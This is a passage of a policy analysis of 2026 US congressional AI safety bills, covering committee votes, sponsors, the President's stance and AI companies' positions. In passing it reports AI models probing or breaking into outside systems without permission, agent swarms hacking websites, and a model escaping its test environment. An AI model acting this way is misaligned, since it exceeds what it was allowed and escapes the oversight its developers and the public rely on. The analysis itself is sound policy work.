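- Valerie Foushee, a North Carolina Democrat, added research on explaining how models reach their outputs.
- George Whitesides, a California Democrat, added the task of assessing trends in AI research that AI systems carry out autonomously.

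The third would partly overlap with Whitesides's separate bill on self-improving AI. None of the three would let the center require companies to do anything.

Obernolte withdrew his amendment to raise the center's authorized budget from $20 million to $100 million a year. He expected to have a better idea of the right amount "when we finally get this bill ready for some floor action", Roll Call reported. Babin did not want the figure to "undermine future progress on the bill". The committee's vote was unanimous partly because members put off settling the budget.

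House Science Committee members withdrew four of the seven proposed amendments to the CAISI bill, including one from Foushee on child safety assessments. Luz Rivas, a California Democrat, wanted to amend a different bill to require an examination of how data centers' energy and water use affects nearby communities. She said the majority had threatened to pull that bill if she offered the amendment. House Science Committee Democrats' *Full Committee Markup of Ten AI Bills* lists her amendment as withdrawn.

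The CREATE AI Act also passed 29 to 0, two years after the Senate committee approved it 19 to 7. By then, committees had approved it three times in two Congresses, but it had not become law. Obernolte told the committee that without shared computing, advanced research might take place only behind closed doors at large companies. That is a good reason to pass the bill. It could give more independent researchers the means to study dangerous behavior in AI systems, but it would do nothing after an incident to control the model responsible.

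### Voluntary flaw reports

The AI Flaw Reporting and Security Enhancement Act, H.R. 9333, deals more directly with incidents. It would direct NIST to consult CISA and set up a program to collect and track reports of vulnerabilities and failures in AI systems, with common definitions and a national database. It also passed 29 to 0.

Reporting would be voluntary, but many companies would probably take part, since some already disclose incidents without a federal program. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes several disclosures that month by Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, whose models had broken into or probed outside systems without permission. A shared database would help NIST compare such cases and warn other developers who might have the same problem.

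Voluntary reporting is least reliable when a report would harm the company. The same roundup cites a New York Times report that OpenAI executives dismissed employees' warnings about weak oversight of model testing to keep releases on schedule. Managers who put the schedule first might also put off reporting an incident if the report could delay a launch. H.R. 9333 would allow them to wait, while the July FRONTIER Act would require them to report a critical safety incident within 72 hours.

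The two approaches could work together if the law required companies to report the most serious incidents and the NIST program collected reports of smaller faults, which might reveal a pattern before anyone got hurt. Congress would need to make the definitions match, or a company might report a serious incident only to the voluntary database and argue that it had met its legal duty.

### What happened after the 2026 markup

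Saxena counted 11 AI bills as cleared by committee that summer. Ten of them are probably those from the June markup. The eleventh may be the USA Act, a bill to strengthen the American role in setting international technical standards. House Science Committee Republicans' *Full Committee Markup of H.R. 3168, H.R. 8437, and H.R. 9326* (2026) lists it on the agenda.

Saxena's article also describes a measure with incident reporting and outside audits. This sounds like the July FRONTIER Act, which had not yet been marked up in early September.

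None of the 11 bills had reached the House floor by 17 September. A full calendar doesn't fully explain this, because the House passed a bill on data centers' effect on energy costs on 16 September. The House then left early and wasn't due back until after the November midterms, according to *Despite calls for Congress to take action on AI* (McDaniel, 2026).

AI safety bills also stalled in the Senate, where Republicans blocked attempts in September to fast-track two of them, Lau and colleagues report. Senators usually try to fast-track a bill by asking for unanimous consent, which a single objection defeats. On 29 September Speaker Mike Johnson joined President Trump and AI executives at the White House and promised "steady hands" but no legislation, according to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026). The companies instead signed a voluntary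 accord.

The 2026 bills therefore face the same end-of-Congress deadline as the 2024 bills. If they miss it, the unanimous votes will have no procedural effect in the next Congress, though they will still be evidence of support.

### Do committees approve only the mild bills?

The markups suggest that committees usually approve AI bills that fund research, order studies or set voluntary standards, and usually don't vote on bills with binding powers, though there are some clear exceptions.

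| Bill | Committee vote | Who would have to do something | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future of AI Innovation Act | Senate Commerce, July 2024, voice vote | NIST and other agencies | Died in January 2025 |
| Thune-Klobuchar bill | Senate Commerce, July 2024, voice vote | Organizations using AI for listed purposes | Died in January 2025 |
| Take It Down Act | Senate Commerce, July 2024, voice vote | Online platforms | Reintroduced; law since May 2025 |
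| PREPARED for AI Act | Senate Homeland Security, July 2024, party-line vote | Federal agencies buying AI | Died in January 2025 |
| CREATE AI Act | Senate Commerce, July 2024, 19 to 7; House Science, June 2026, 29 to 0 | The government, as provider of computing | 2024 bill died; no House floor vote on the new one by 17 September 2026 |
| AI Security and Innovation Act (CAISI) | House Science, June 2026, 29 to 0 | NIST | No House floor vote by 17 September 2026 |
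| AI Flaw Reporting and Security Enhancement Act | House Science, June 2026, 29 to 0 | NIST; companies may choose to report | No House floor vote by 17 September 2026 |

The Take It Down Act was among the AI bills approved in committee in July 2024 (Axios, 2024), and it later became law. It requires platforms to remove intimate images published without consent, including AI-generated ones, within 48 hours of a valid request. The Senate passed it in December 2024, but the House didn't act before the Congress ended. Its sponsors reintroduced it in January 2025, the House passed it 409 to 2 in April, and President Trump signed it on 19 May.

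Restarting the process therefore delayed that bill by less than five months. But it had advantages that a frontier bill might lack. Cruz, by then the committee's chair, was its lead sponsor. He had earlier cited it as a model of targeted regulation in a statement published in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Congress Should Not Allow a Big Govt-Big Tech Takeover of AI*. The first lady campaigned for it, and the harm was easy to recognize. It also regulated what platforms do with images and did not regulate the development of AI models.

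The PREPARED for AI Act would have set rules for federal agencies buying AI. JD Supra reported that the Senate Homeland Security Committee approved AI procurement legislation on a party-line vote in the same week as the Commerce markup. FastDemocracy's *PREPARED for AI Act* shows that the bill reached the Senate calendar on 16 December 2024 and went no further.

Of the AI bills that passed a committee vote, the ENFORCE Act came closest to frontier regulation. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it by a wide margin in May 2024. The bill would have made it easier for the Commerce Department to restrict exports of powerful AI systems. This is a binding power over the models themselves, but it applies only when a model or its weights go abroad. It would not have stopped an American company from releasing a dangerous model through an online service in the United States.

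Committees have approved binding rules on AI, but not a power to test frontier models before release in the United States or to shut them down. Among the domestic bills, the Thune-Klobuchar bill came closest to addressing these powers, but it expressly denied the Commerce Department the power to block a release after reading a risk report.

The House Science Committee's bills call for more research and standards partly because the committee oversees NIST and the National Science Foundation, which mostly do that work. House bills that regulate companies usually go to the Energy and Commerce Committee. The Science Committee's June markup was therefore very unlikely to produce a licensing regime, and its results are weak evidence of whether the full House would accept one.

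Obernolte and Trahan's June draft combined the CAISI and research-resource measures with duties for frontier developers. Three weeks later, the Science Committee unanimously passed separate bills containing the first two measures. The duties went into the July FRONTIER Act, which got no markup in the weeks that followed. The frontier duties were more controversial and came with preemption. The sponsors were largely the same, so their standing in Congress can't explain the different outcomes.

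After an incident, congressional leaders could add FRONTIER's reporting duty and emergency orders to the CAISI bill. Twenty-nine members have supported that bill, but they voted for a testing center with no power over companies. Some would want to reconsider if the amended bill let the government take a model offline.

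## Sponsors, party leaders and the President

The 29 to 0 vote for Obernolte's CAISI bill shows that members of both parties will support AI model testing that is voluntary for companies. Support for bills that would bind developers is harder to measure, because no committee has voted on any of the main frontier bills.

### What the sponsor counts show

Members can show support for a colleague's bill by cosponsoring it. The table counts lead sponsors and cosponsors together. Most figures are from the day the sponsors announced the bill, so more members may have signed on since. The figure for the Hawley-Blumenthal Senate bill is from December 2025, when the bill had one Democratic cosponsor and no Republican ones.

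| Bill | Republicans | Democrats | Sponsors with influence over its progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Romney bill | 2 | 2, plus an independent who sits with them | Jerry Moran, on Senate Commerce; Romney retired in January 2025 |
| Hawley-Blumenthal bill | 1 | 1 | Neither is on Senate Commerce or Senate Energy |
| July FRONTIER Act | 3 | 3 | Obernolte, Trahan, Houchin and Peters, on House Energy and Commerce |
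| Revised FRONTIER Act | 0 | 1 | Trahan, on House Energy and Commerce |
| Lieu-Moran bill | 1 | 1 | Lieu, vice chair of the House Democrats |
| Senate draft (negotiators) | 2 | 1 | Thune, majority leader; Cruz, chair of Senate Commerce; Klobuchar, on the committee |
| MONITOR Act | 0 | 1 | Schiff isn't on Senate Commerce |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | 1 | 2 | None is on House Energy and Commerce |

None of these sponsor counts is close to a majority. The July FRONTIER Act's six sponsors are about 1.4% of the House, but three come from each party, and four sit on the committee that would probably do most of the work on the bill. That makes it better placed for enactment than a bill with 30 sponsors from one party and none on the committee.

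Even a long list of cosponsors can't force a vote. The Kids Online Safety Act had about 70 Senate cosponsors in 2024 and passed the Senate 91 to 3. Speaker Mike Johnson had doubts about the bill, and the House never voted on it.

The Senate draft's negotiators could schedule markups and votes themselves, and in September 2026 they had an unusually good opportunity to do so.

### The warnings of September 2026

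Early that month, several current and former employees of Anthropic and OpenAI said publicly that their companies' products could threaten human survival. One of them was Jacob Coxon, a former safety researcher at Anthropic. Heads of some of the largest AI companies then called for slower development, according to The New Daily's *Trump* (2026). Thune told Kight (2026), in *Thune believes Trump is willing to listen on AI guardrails*, that he and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, discussed AI safety by phone before Amodei's latest public warning.

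Hawley and Blumenthal took the opportunity to demand a vote on their bill. In a letter to congressional leaders, which Solender obtained, they cited swarms of AI agents that had hacked public websites and wrote that "Industry-led evaluations are not enough." Hawley's case was fairly modest. According to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026), he said the administration was already doing some testing informally and that he wanted to "firm it up".

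Thune preferred his own bill with Klobuchar. He talked to her about it on 12 September and told reporters two days later that "Congress has a job to do" (Kight, Nichols and Santaliz, *Thune sees role for Congress on AI — Trump does not*, 2026). Aides said the new draft built on the pair's 2023 bill, although the two differed in scope. The negotiators were considering letting the Commerce Secretary ask developers for proof that they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026).

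In *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks*, Gold (2026) judged the draft to be the AI safety bill most likely to advance that year. But Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, was not part of the negotiations and had already publicly criticized them. She wanted strong federal standards and independent testing, and she opposed overriding state laws if the federal standard was too weak.

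Thune told Kight that he and the Democrats disagreed on two main points:

- **Testing before release:** The draft let companies choose whether to take part. Democrats wanted to make it mandatory.
- **Rulemaking:** Cantwell wanted the Commerce Department to have power to write AI rules. Thune worried that this could give the executive branch too much power.

Both points affect how the law would work in an emergency. If testing were voluntary, officials deciding whether to block a release might have little evidence except what the company gave them. If the law granted no rulemaking power, Congress would have to write the technical requirements into the statute and amend it whenever they went out of date. Thune's concern is also reasonable, because a President could use broad rulemaking power to favor some companies over others.

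Klobuchar was trying to recruit Cantwell and Chris Coons, a Delaware Democrat, as cosponsors. Cantwell's support would have mattered far more than most, because other Democrats on the committee would probably have followed her.

She didn't sign on in time. Cruz said his committee was working hard on a possible AI markup but needed agreement between the parties. John Barrasso, who counts votes for the Senate Republicans, saw no proposal that was ready for a vote. By 29 September, Cruz and Klobuchar both said the talks had stalled (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). Cruz said any markup would have to wait for the lame-duck session between the election and the new Congress.

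In the House, Johnson said that AI companies "can self-police, they can self-regulate". The day before, he had been a little more open, telling reporters that "we may need to do something" but that guardrails already existed. Even Obernolte doubted that keeping the House in session for more of September would produce a law.

Congress passed no frontier AI law in response to the warnings, but members started new work. Russell Fry, a South Carolina Republican, and Suhas Subramanyam founded a caucus for small AI businesses, which also aims to begin work on a federal framework. In October, Cantwell published six principles for legislation and executive action on catastrophic risks in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI* (2026). They included a federal role in testing, according to Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell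 looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026). Trahan's revised bill, the SAFE AI Act and the MONITOR Act followed.

The talks are only limited evidence of what Congress would do after a real disaster. In September 2026 members were mostly responding to warnings and to hacks that had killed nobody, so they were under much less pressure. Solender notes that the parties cooperate most often in crises, citing the 2022 gun safety law, which followed the murder of 19 children and two teachers at a school in Texas. A disaster might have pushed Thune and Cantwell to compromise, but they would still have had to settle the same two disputes, and their talks were at a standstill 19 days after Gold reported momentum.

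### The President's position

President Trump was the most prominent opponent of a new law. On 14 September he called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax" and posted that the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART" president. He also responded to Amodei's call for a slowdown by saying that AI would do more good than bad (Hagstrom, 2026, *Trump responds to rising AI safety concerns*).

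Thune thought this public position was firmer than the private one. He had spoken to Trump as the issue heated up, and told Kight that the President was "not really dug in" against guardrails but preferred companies to work out how to secure their own systems. Thune had a bill to promote, so he had a reason to sound optimistic. Still, Trump did change his tone over the next month:

- The voluntary accord that AI executives signed at the White House on 29 September called for stronger internal controls and reviews of models. The vice president used the occasion to praise working with AI companies over regulating them, as Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, reported.
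- On 4 October Trump announced the SI Force (short for Super Intelligence Force), the body that later told developers to hire outside auditors. Xinhua's *Trump announces new federal task force to coordinate AI efforts* (2026) reported that Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, would lead it and that it would answer to Trump and the White House chief of staff.
- In mid-October Trump told a rally in Arizona that superintelligence might in some cases become too powerful and that such cases needed watching, according to the Russian newspaper Kommersant's *Трамп согласился с необходимостью «присмотра» за ИИ* (2026).

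Trump has moved from dismissing the danger to accepting some oversight, as long as the White House controls it. This doesn't commit him to signing a bill. He might accept one that puts the administration's existing reviews into law, which is roughly what Hawley says he wants. The July FRONTIER Act would be harder for him to accept, because its exclusivity clause would limit his emergency powers and he has insisted that he alone should have authority to regulate AI.

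### Why leaders disagree about a new law

Republican leaders cite competition with China more often than any other argument. Johnson says the United States would lose its lead under a moratorium on AI development, and Thune also describes a race with China. If a Chinese company reached a dangerous capability first, American safety rules wouldn't apply to it, and American officials would know less about it.

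This is a good argument against a long pause, but most of the frontier bills don't include a pause. It is a stronger argument against the SAFE AI Act, which would let officials limit how fast capabilities grow. China has required security reviews of many public chatbots since 2023, contrary to Trump's claim that it will do nothing to stand in AI's way, though those reviews mostly concern political content.

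Trump also argues that the government already has "tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power" over AI companies. The Commerce Department's use of export controls against Anthropic's models in June 2026 partly supports this. But Congress wrote those controls for foreign trade, and they don't require companies to report incidents or submit models for testing before release. Criminal law mostly applies after someone has done harm, and it is unclear whom prosecutors would charge if a model acted against its developer's instructions.

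Johnson adds that Congress isn't expert in AI because its members don't work in the frontier labs. He has said he has never used an AI chatbot. Congress's lack of expertise is a reason for members not to write technical standards themselves, but also a reason to give the job to an agency that can hire experts. Thom Tillis, a retiring North Carolina Republican, takes a middle position. He rejected Trump's "hoax" label and wanted companies to work out their own rules first, after which Congress could write some of them into law, with consequences for companies that broke them.

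Supporters of legislation think voluntary promises are too easy to drop when a product launch is at stake. In a letter dated 19 November, John Hickenlooper, a Colorado Democrat, argues that the near-term risk of catastrophe grows as models improve, and suggests considering a ban on AI systems that improve themselves (Senator Hickenlooper's office, 2026). Hakeem Jeffries, the House Democratic leader, has called for slower development. Trahan is concerned partly about openness, and wants the Commerce Department to handle AI safety in public so that it isn't "buried inside the national security apparatus". She said this before Trump put the head of the intelligence agencies in charge of the SI Force.

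AI also seems to matter to many voters. *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI* (Hickok and Rotenberg, 2026) cites exit polls in which more than half of midterm voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. Because the question combined the two subjects, some of those voters could have been thinking about electricity bills rather than the risk of a model escaping its developer.

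### What changes in January 2027

Democrats won both chambers in the November midterms and take control on 3 January. Jeffries is set to become Speaker, and Johnson would lose control over what reaches the House floor. Cantwell, the senior Democrat on Senate Commerce, is in line to replace Cruz as chair and decide which AI bills get a markup. Her conditions on testing and state law would then be the starting point for any bill from that committee. Democrats would still need support from Republicans like Obernolte and Hawley, who would be in the minority.

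Hickenlooper wrote that Democrats could hold as many as 56 Senate seats. With 56, they would need at least four Republicans to reach the 60 votes required to end debate. That looks possible, because Hawley, Jerry Moran, Thune and Cruz have all sponsored or negotiated a frontier bill. But they haven't supported the same bill, and Thune's draft made testing optional. Thune may also need a new Democratic partner, because Klobuchar ran for governor of Minnesota in 2026.

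Chris Van Hollen of Maryland made AI regulation central to his challenge to Chuck Schumer for the leadership of the Senate Democrats (Popli, 2026, *Van Hollen Puts AI at Center of His Challenge to Schumer*). He promised to advance bipartisan bills with mandatory independent evaluation and liability for developers (Giella, 2026, *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan*). The contest gives both candidates a reason to promise early action on AI.

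Several members also want a new committee. Ben Ray Luján, a New Mexico Democrat, called for a bipartisan Senate select committee in September (Keith, 2026, *Luján Calls for Bipartisan Senate Select Committee on AI*), and Hickenlooper repeated the idea after the election. Van Hollen prefers a joint House-Senate committee. Lieu has privately proposed a select committee to House Democratic leaders.

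A single committee could bring together AI work that is now spread across many committees. It might also speed up a law, depending on its powers. The Senate's intelligence committee can send bills to the full chamber, while its committee on aging can only study problems and hold hearings. Hickenlooper wants the AI committee to complement the existing ones, which suggests that Commerce would keep control of the main bills. If an incident happened in January, Cantwell could hold a markup while the new committee was still hiring staff. Hickok and Rotenberg think Schumer lost a chance to build a sound basis for policy by holding the 2023 forums in private, and they want the next leader to work in the open.

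Democrats will also gain subpoena power, which they could use to demand a developer's records after an incident without waiting for a new law. Jeffries has promised to investigate Nvidia and what he called Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's "corrupt abuse of power" (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026, *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda*). Investigating Lutnick could complicate the frontier bills, most of which would give new powers to his department. Democrats who distrust him may insist on a more independent regulator or quicker court review.

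The President could still veto whatever they pass. If every member voted, an override would need 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, including 11 Republican senators even if Democrats held 56 seats. Finding 11 who will vote against a President of their own party is much harder than finding four for a compromise. Trump could also let a bill become law by neither signing nor vetoing it for ten days, not counting Sundays, as long as Congress was still in session. After a disaster, that would let him accept a law he had opposed without endorsing it.

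## What AI developers have said about specific bills

President Trump prefers companies to secure their own systems, so he would probably sign a law more readily if the companies had asked for it. OpenAI and Anthropic have both asked Congress for a law, but there is no public record of either endorsing any of the main frontier bills as a whole.

Headlines often report that a company supports a bill when it has only backed a single provision or agreed that Congress should act. The table distinguishes between these positions for seven large developers, including SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company.

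| Company | 2024 bill on the AI Safety Institute | Hawley-Blumenthal bill | Great American AI Act (June draft) | July FRONTIER Act | Senate draft | Revised FRONTIER, MONITOR and SAFE AI Acts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Endorsed the bill, about 31 July 2024 | | | Backed the audit provision, 15 September 2026 | Supported the talks, September 2026 | |
| Anthropic | Supported the aim, October 2024 | | Principle only: no override of state law without a rigorous federal one, 10 June 2026 | | Sceptical of the talks, September 2026 | |
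| Google | | | | | | |
| Microsoft | Endorsed the bill, about 31 July 2024 | | | | | |
| Meta | Endorsed the bill, about 31 July 2024 | | | | | |
| Amazon | | | | | | |
| SpaceXAI | | | | | | |

An empty cell means that the company has made no known public statement on the bill. The company may still have had a view, because companies often share their views on a bill only with congressional staff. Gold reported that frontier labs were already commenting on the text of the Senate draft in September, before the public could read it.

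The only full endorsements are for the mildest bill, the Future of AI Innovation Act, which would have let companies refuse any test. Anthropic's entry in that column refers to the October 2024 letter to Congress, which OpenAI also signed.

The Hawley-Blumenthal column is blank even though the bill has been public since September 2025. Developers had plenty to object to, including fines of at least $1 million a day and a duty to hand over model weights on request. They may have thought a bill with two sponsors wasn't worth opposing publicly.

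### OpenAI's blueprint and its later requests

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, asked senators to regulate AI in May 2023. Axios (2025) reported that two years later, Altman and executives from AMD, CoreWeave and Microsoft pressed the Senate Commerce Committee for minimal regulation and as much government support as possible, to keep the United States ahead of China.

OpenAI changed course again on 2 June 2026, when it published a blueprint for a federal law. This is the framework that the Institute for Security and Technology reproduced and criticized. OpenAI's main proposals were:

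- Congress would turn the common parts of the California, New York and Illinois laws into federal law and then override the states. OpenAI calls this "reverse federalism".
- Developers would assess severe risks, publish how they manage them and hire an outside auditor every year.
- CAISI would evaluate each frontier model before release but couldn't stop it. If CAISI missed its deadline, the developer could go ahead.
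- Developers would remain liable for severe harms, with no blanket protection from lawsuits.

Congress could override state laws on the day it passed OpenAI's blueprint, but CAISI might need years to work out how to measure loss of control or AI that speeds up its own development. Fatima Faisal Khan, who wrote the institute's critique, warns that the state laws could be gone before the federal system works. OpenAI also left "severe risk" undefined, although its proposals on evaluation, whistleblowers and liability all depend on that term. A committee would have to do a lot of drafting before it could use the blueprint after an incident.

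Altman took the plan to congressional leaders the next day, and told Semafor that policymakers could reconcile it with Trump's new order on voluntary reviews. Obernolte and Trahan published their draft the day after that. It proposed a similar exchange, with federal safety rules overriding state ones, but the similarity is not evidence that OpenAI endorsed the draft.

In September, OpenAI asked Congress for mandatory rules based on what models can do, with testing protocols, independent assessment, incident reporting and evaluation gates before deployment, according to *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* (Stanciuc, 2026). Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, wrote that Congress should have "a bias toward meaningful action over policy perfection".

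On 15 September Lehane told lawmakers at a roundtable that OpenAI supported the independent audits in the July FRONTIER Act. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reported that the company had never before backed a federal requirement for outsiders to assess developers' work, and that it supported only parts of the bill. Lehane's statement therefore isn't evidence that OpenAI supports the emergency orders or prison terms.

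A day earlier, Gold and Wu (2026), in *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress*, had described OpenAI as the most supportive company in the Senate talks. That support is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's public request, because the Senate draft let companies decide whether to test before release. Lehane's preference for action over perfection could explain the support, as could a preference for a weaker law.

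On 30 November Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, went further in principle. They wrote in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* that there was reason "to place limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people", and proposed a starting point for shared safety standards. The SAFE AI Act, released in draft days later, would let CAISI set binding limits on capability growth. Backing that power would be the clearest sign yet that OpenAI would accept a limit it couldn't change by itself.

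### Anthropic's framework and its leaked draft

Anthropic published its own framework on 10 June, eight days after OpenAI's. It proposed testing modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration's certification of aircraft. The framework would let the government block or reverse a deployment that failed. Anthropic also told Congress that day not to block state AI rules without a "rigorous" federal law on catastrophic risks, according to *Anthropic urges US to not block state AI regulations* (Sunil, 2026).

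Four months later Politico obtained a draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to congressional offices. The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, as CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* (2026) reported. The process would work roughly like this:

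1. An independent evaluator registers with the Commerce Department and assesses a developer and its models from time to time. The developer may pay the evaluator, as long as the fee doesn't depend on the result.
2. If the evaluator finds an imminent risk of a listed kind, it tells the department within 72 hours of finishing the assessment.
3. The department asks a federal court to block the model, using the evaluator's assessment as evidence.

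Politico reported the first two steps, as relayed in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, described the third in a public defence of the draft. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes that defence at length in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*.

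Suppose an evaluator finds that a model is about to cripple hospital networks. Under the July FRONTIER Act, the Secretary could stop the model by serving an order and hold the hearing later. Under Anthropic's draft, the model would keep running until government lawyers persuaded a judge to stop it, which they might do the same day.

Cimino argues that the power to halt a model is substantial and could be abused, so courts should apply a meaningful standard. Anthropic has reason to worry, since Commerce used export controls meant for other purposes to block access to its new models in June. Mowshowitz, a commentator on AI, replies that some harms from frontier AI can't be undone, so the government must be able to shut a model down first and argue afterwards. Mowshowitz also points out that officials would probably know only what an evaluator chosen by the company told them. Mowshowitz has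 the better argument for the first few days of an emergency, and quick court review after a shutdown would address most of Cimino's concern.

Critics also thought the draft's threshold of harm was too high. Cimino answered that it came straight from California law, but accepted that it was probably time to revisit it. The July FRONTIER Act uses the same numbers, so the objection applies to it too. The two may list different dangers, though. Politico described Anthropic's list as covering biological weapons, cyberattacks and models that evade their developers' controls. If that is the whole list, Anthropic's draft would not cover help with a nerve agent, while FRONTIER includes chemical weapons.

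Hashim called Anthropic's draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and thought the company's business interests had outweighed its safety concerns. Hashim's worry that the draft would weaken the government's existing powers may be misplaced, since Cimino says the draft would leave export controls and other national security authorities unchanged. If Cimino is right, the FRONTIER Act's exclusivity clause would take more power from the government than Anthropic's draft would.

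According to Gold (2026), in *Anthropic’s leaked AI bill sparks backlash*, the leak put a company known for promoting safety on the defensive. Within days Anthropic said it would revise the draft, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*. Cimino promised to make clearer that states could set standards for evaluators and regulate a developer's ability to shut down its models. An Anthropic spokesperson had said the draft represented the June framework, but the two are hard to reconcile. The framework would have let the government block any deployment that failed its tests, while the October draft would allow this only through a court, and only when there was an imminent danger and the prospect of mass casualties or huge losses.

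Anthropic also had doubts about the Senate draft. Gold and Wu grouped the company with Democrats and safety groups who feared the talks would let the industry police itself. Newsquawk, a financial news service, relayed a Punchbowl report that Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar had been close to proposing a bill when disagreements with Anthropic put the bill on hold. If that is right, the dispute between Thune and Cantwell wasn't the only obstacle. Nobody has published Anthropic's objections, so it isn't clear whether the company wanted stricter or looser terms.

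### The companies that said less

The other five developers mostly leave the public argument to OpenAI, Anthropic and their trade associations. TechNet, which represents technology executives, supported the principle of national rules when it welcomed the Great American AI Act draft as a way to advance the conversation about them and avoid conflicting state rules. When Obernolte and Trahan introduced the July FRONTIER Act, TechNet called for a federal framework for evaluating national security risks and described their earlier draft, which had a broader override of state law, as "a constructive starting point".

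Rep. Lori Trahan's office published praise for the July bill from about ten think tanks, research groups and advocates, but none from an AI developer. A company that wanted the whole bill could easily have added a sentence of praise. The sponsors had kept the audits that some in the industry complained about in June, but dropped much of the override that companies had wanted in return.

### Lobbying and campaign money

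Companies must file quarterly reports on their federal lobbying. The reports list the total spent and the subjects discussed, often by bill number, but not which side the company took. In 2024 Meta reported about $24 million, OpenAI about $1.8 million and Anthropic about $0.7 million. Those totals cover every subject the companies lobbied on, so they are very weak evidence of support for any frontier bill.

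The 2025 moratorium is more revealing because it offered companies relief from state laws without adding federal safety rules. The Financial Times reported that lobbyists for Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta were pressing the Senate to pass it. That March, OpenAI had asked the White House to give companies relief from state rules if they voluntarily shared their models with the government. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued against the moratorium in The New York Times.

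By September 2026 OpenAI was lobbying Congress to act, publicly and privately, according to the privacy association IAPP. Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI had also begun spending on elections to influence AI rules, according to Chalfant (2026) in *Debatable*.

Leading the Future, a super PAC (a committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections), started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments. Its first backers included Brockman and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. It favors a single national framework, and one of its first targets was Alex Bores, a New York legislator running for Congress who had sponsored the state's frontier safety law. An opposing group, Public First Action, supports candidates who want stronger safeguards. Anthropic gave it $20 million in February 2026.

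Brockman's position is the hardest to reconcile with OpenAI's. The state law Bores sponsored mainly requires safety plans and incident reports, both of which OpenAI now wants Congress to require. Spending money to defeat Bores goes well beyond preferring a federal law, even if Brockman thinks only Congress should impose these requirements.

Anthropic's donation to Public First fits its public position better, but it also complicates the evidence, because Brad Carson, who helps lead Public First, is president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, one of the most vocal critics of the June draft. Carson may well have held the same views without the donation, but a member of Congress who hears from both him and Anthropic should know about the connection.

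### Concern about risk, or an advantage over rivals?

Many critics think the companies want federal law mainly to escape state law and burden their competitors. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project told Gizmodo that the June draft would give OpenAI, Meta, Google and Anthropic more power while requiring less oversight than state laws. OpenAI's blueprint and Anthropic's draft both include an override of state law, which supports the suspicion that the companies want to escape it.

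The second half depends on how Congress writes the rules. The Institute for Security and Technology compares OpenAI's audits and evaluations to a tollbooth at the point where a start-up tries to reach the frontier. If an audit cost $5 million a year, a start-up with $50 million in annual revenue would spend a tenth of that revenue on it. Anthropic earned $5 million about every 40 minutes in the third quarter of 2026.

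The July FRONTIER Act mostly avoids this, because it requires yearly audits only of companies whose AI spending over three years exceeds $1 billion. For a company at that threshold, $5 million is about 1.5% of average annual AI spending. Scott Franklin, one of the bill's Republican sponsors, said in the announcement from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office that the bill would spare smaller innovators unnecessary red tape. OpenAI's support for the bill's audits is therefore poor evidence of a plan to shut out rivals, although the audits would cost OpenAI very little.

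The critics have a stronger case on open-weight models. Axios's *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reported that both companies were warning policymakers about powerful open models, and that developers of closed models stood to gain from closer scrutiny of open ones. The danger is real, since nobody can recall published weights, but a company that sells access to closed models has a commercial reason to stress it.

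A company can have both motives, and different people inside it can have different ones. OpenAI's record looks more opportunistic than Anthropic's, because its position on regulation has shifted with the political mood in Washington since 2023. Lehane attributes the latest change to "a new chapter in AI capabilities", which is plausible after one of OpenAI's models escaped its test environment. Anthropic deserves credit for opposing the moratorium, but its October draft shows that it too would settle for much less than it asks for in public.

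The three newest proposals are a good test of developers' priorities because they keep stronger state laws in place. A company worried mainly about catastrophe should be willing to support at least one of them, while a company that mainly wants preemption would have little reason to. None of the seven developers had a publicly known position on any of the three by 6 December 2026. This is not yet strong evidence against them, since two of the texts were only days old.

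The edits companies send to congressional staff would be even better evidence. They would reveal whether OpenAI asked the Senate negotiators to make testing mandatory or keep it voluntary, and so whether its September statement was sincere or mostly for show. Committees could publish the comments they receive on a draft, as federal agencies usually do with proposed rules.

Members can also look at how companies handle their own accidents. In a September letter to Senate leaders, published by ARI, advocacy groups complained that AI companies had not been fully open about loss-of-control incidents with unreleased models. A developer that wants mandatory incident reporting could start before Congress acts by sending CAISI a report within 72 hours of every escape, including the embarrassing ones.

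## Six possible incidents tested against the bills

Prompt incident reports help only if the law covers the incident. Six very different kinds of incident could push Congress to act. The questions for each are whether a bill covers the AI system, whether the bill would have given anyone a duty beforehand, and what it would let the government do afterwards.

The table assumes that each bill is already law, that officials have written the rules and that the model exceeds any compute threshold. The SAFE AI Act's sponsors are still revising it, so its entries could change.

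| Incident | Is the system covered? | Duty beforehand | Power afterwards | Closest fit |
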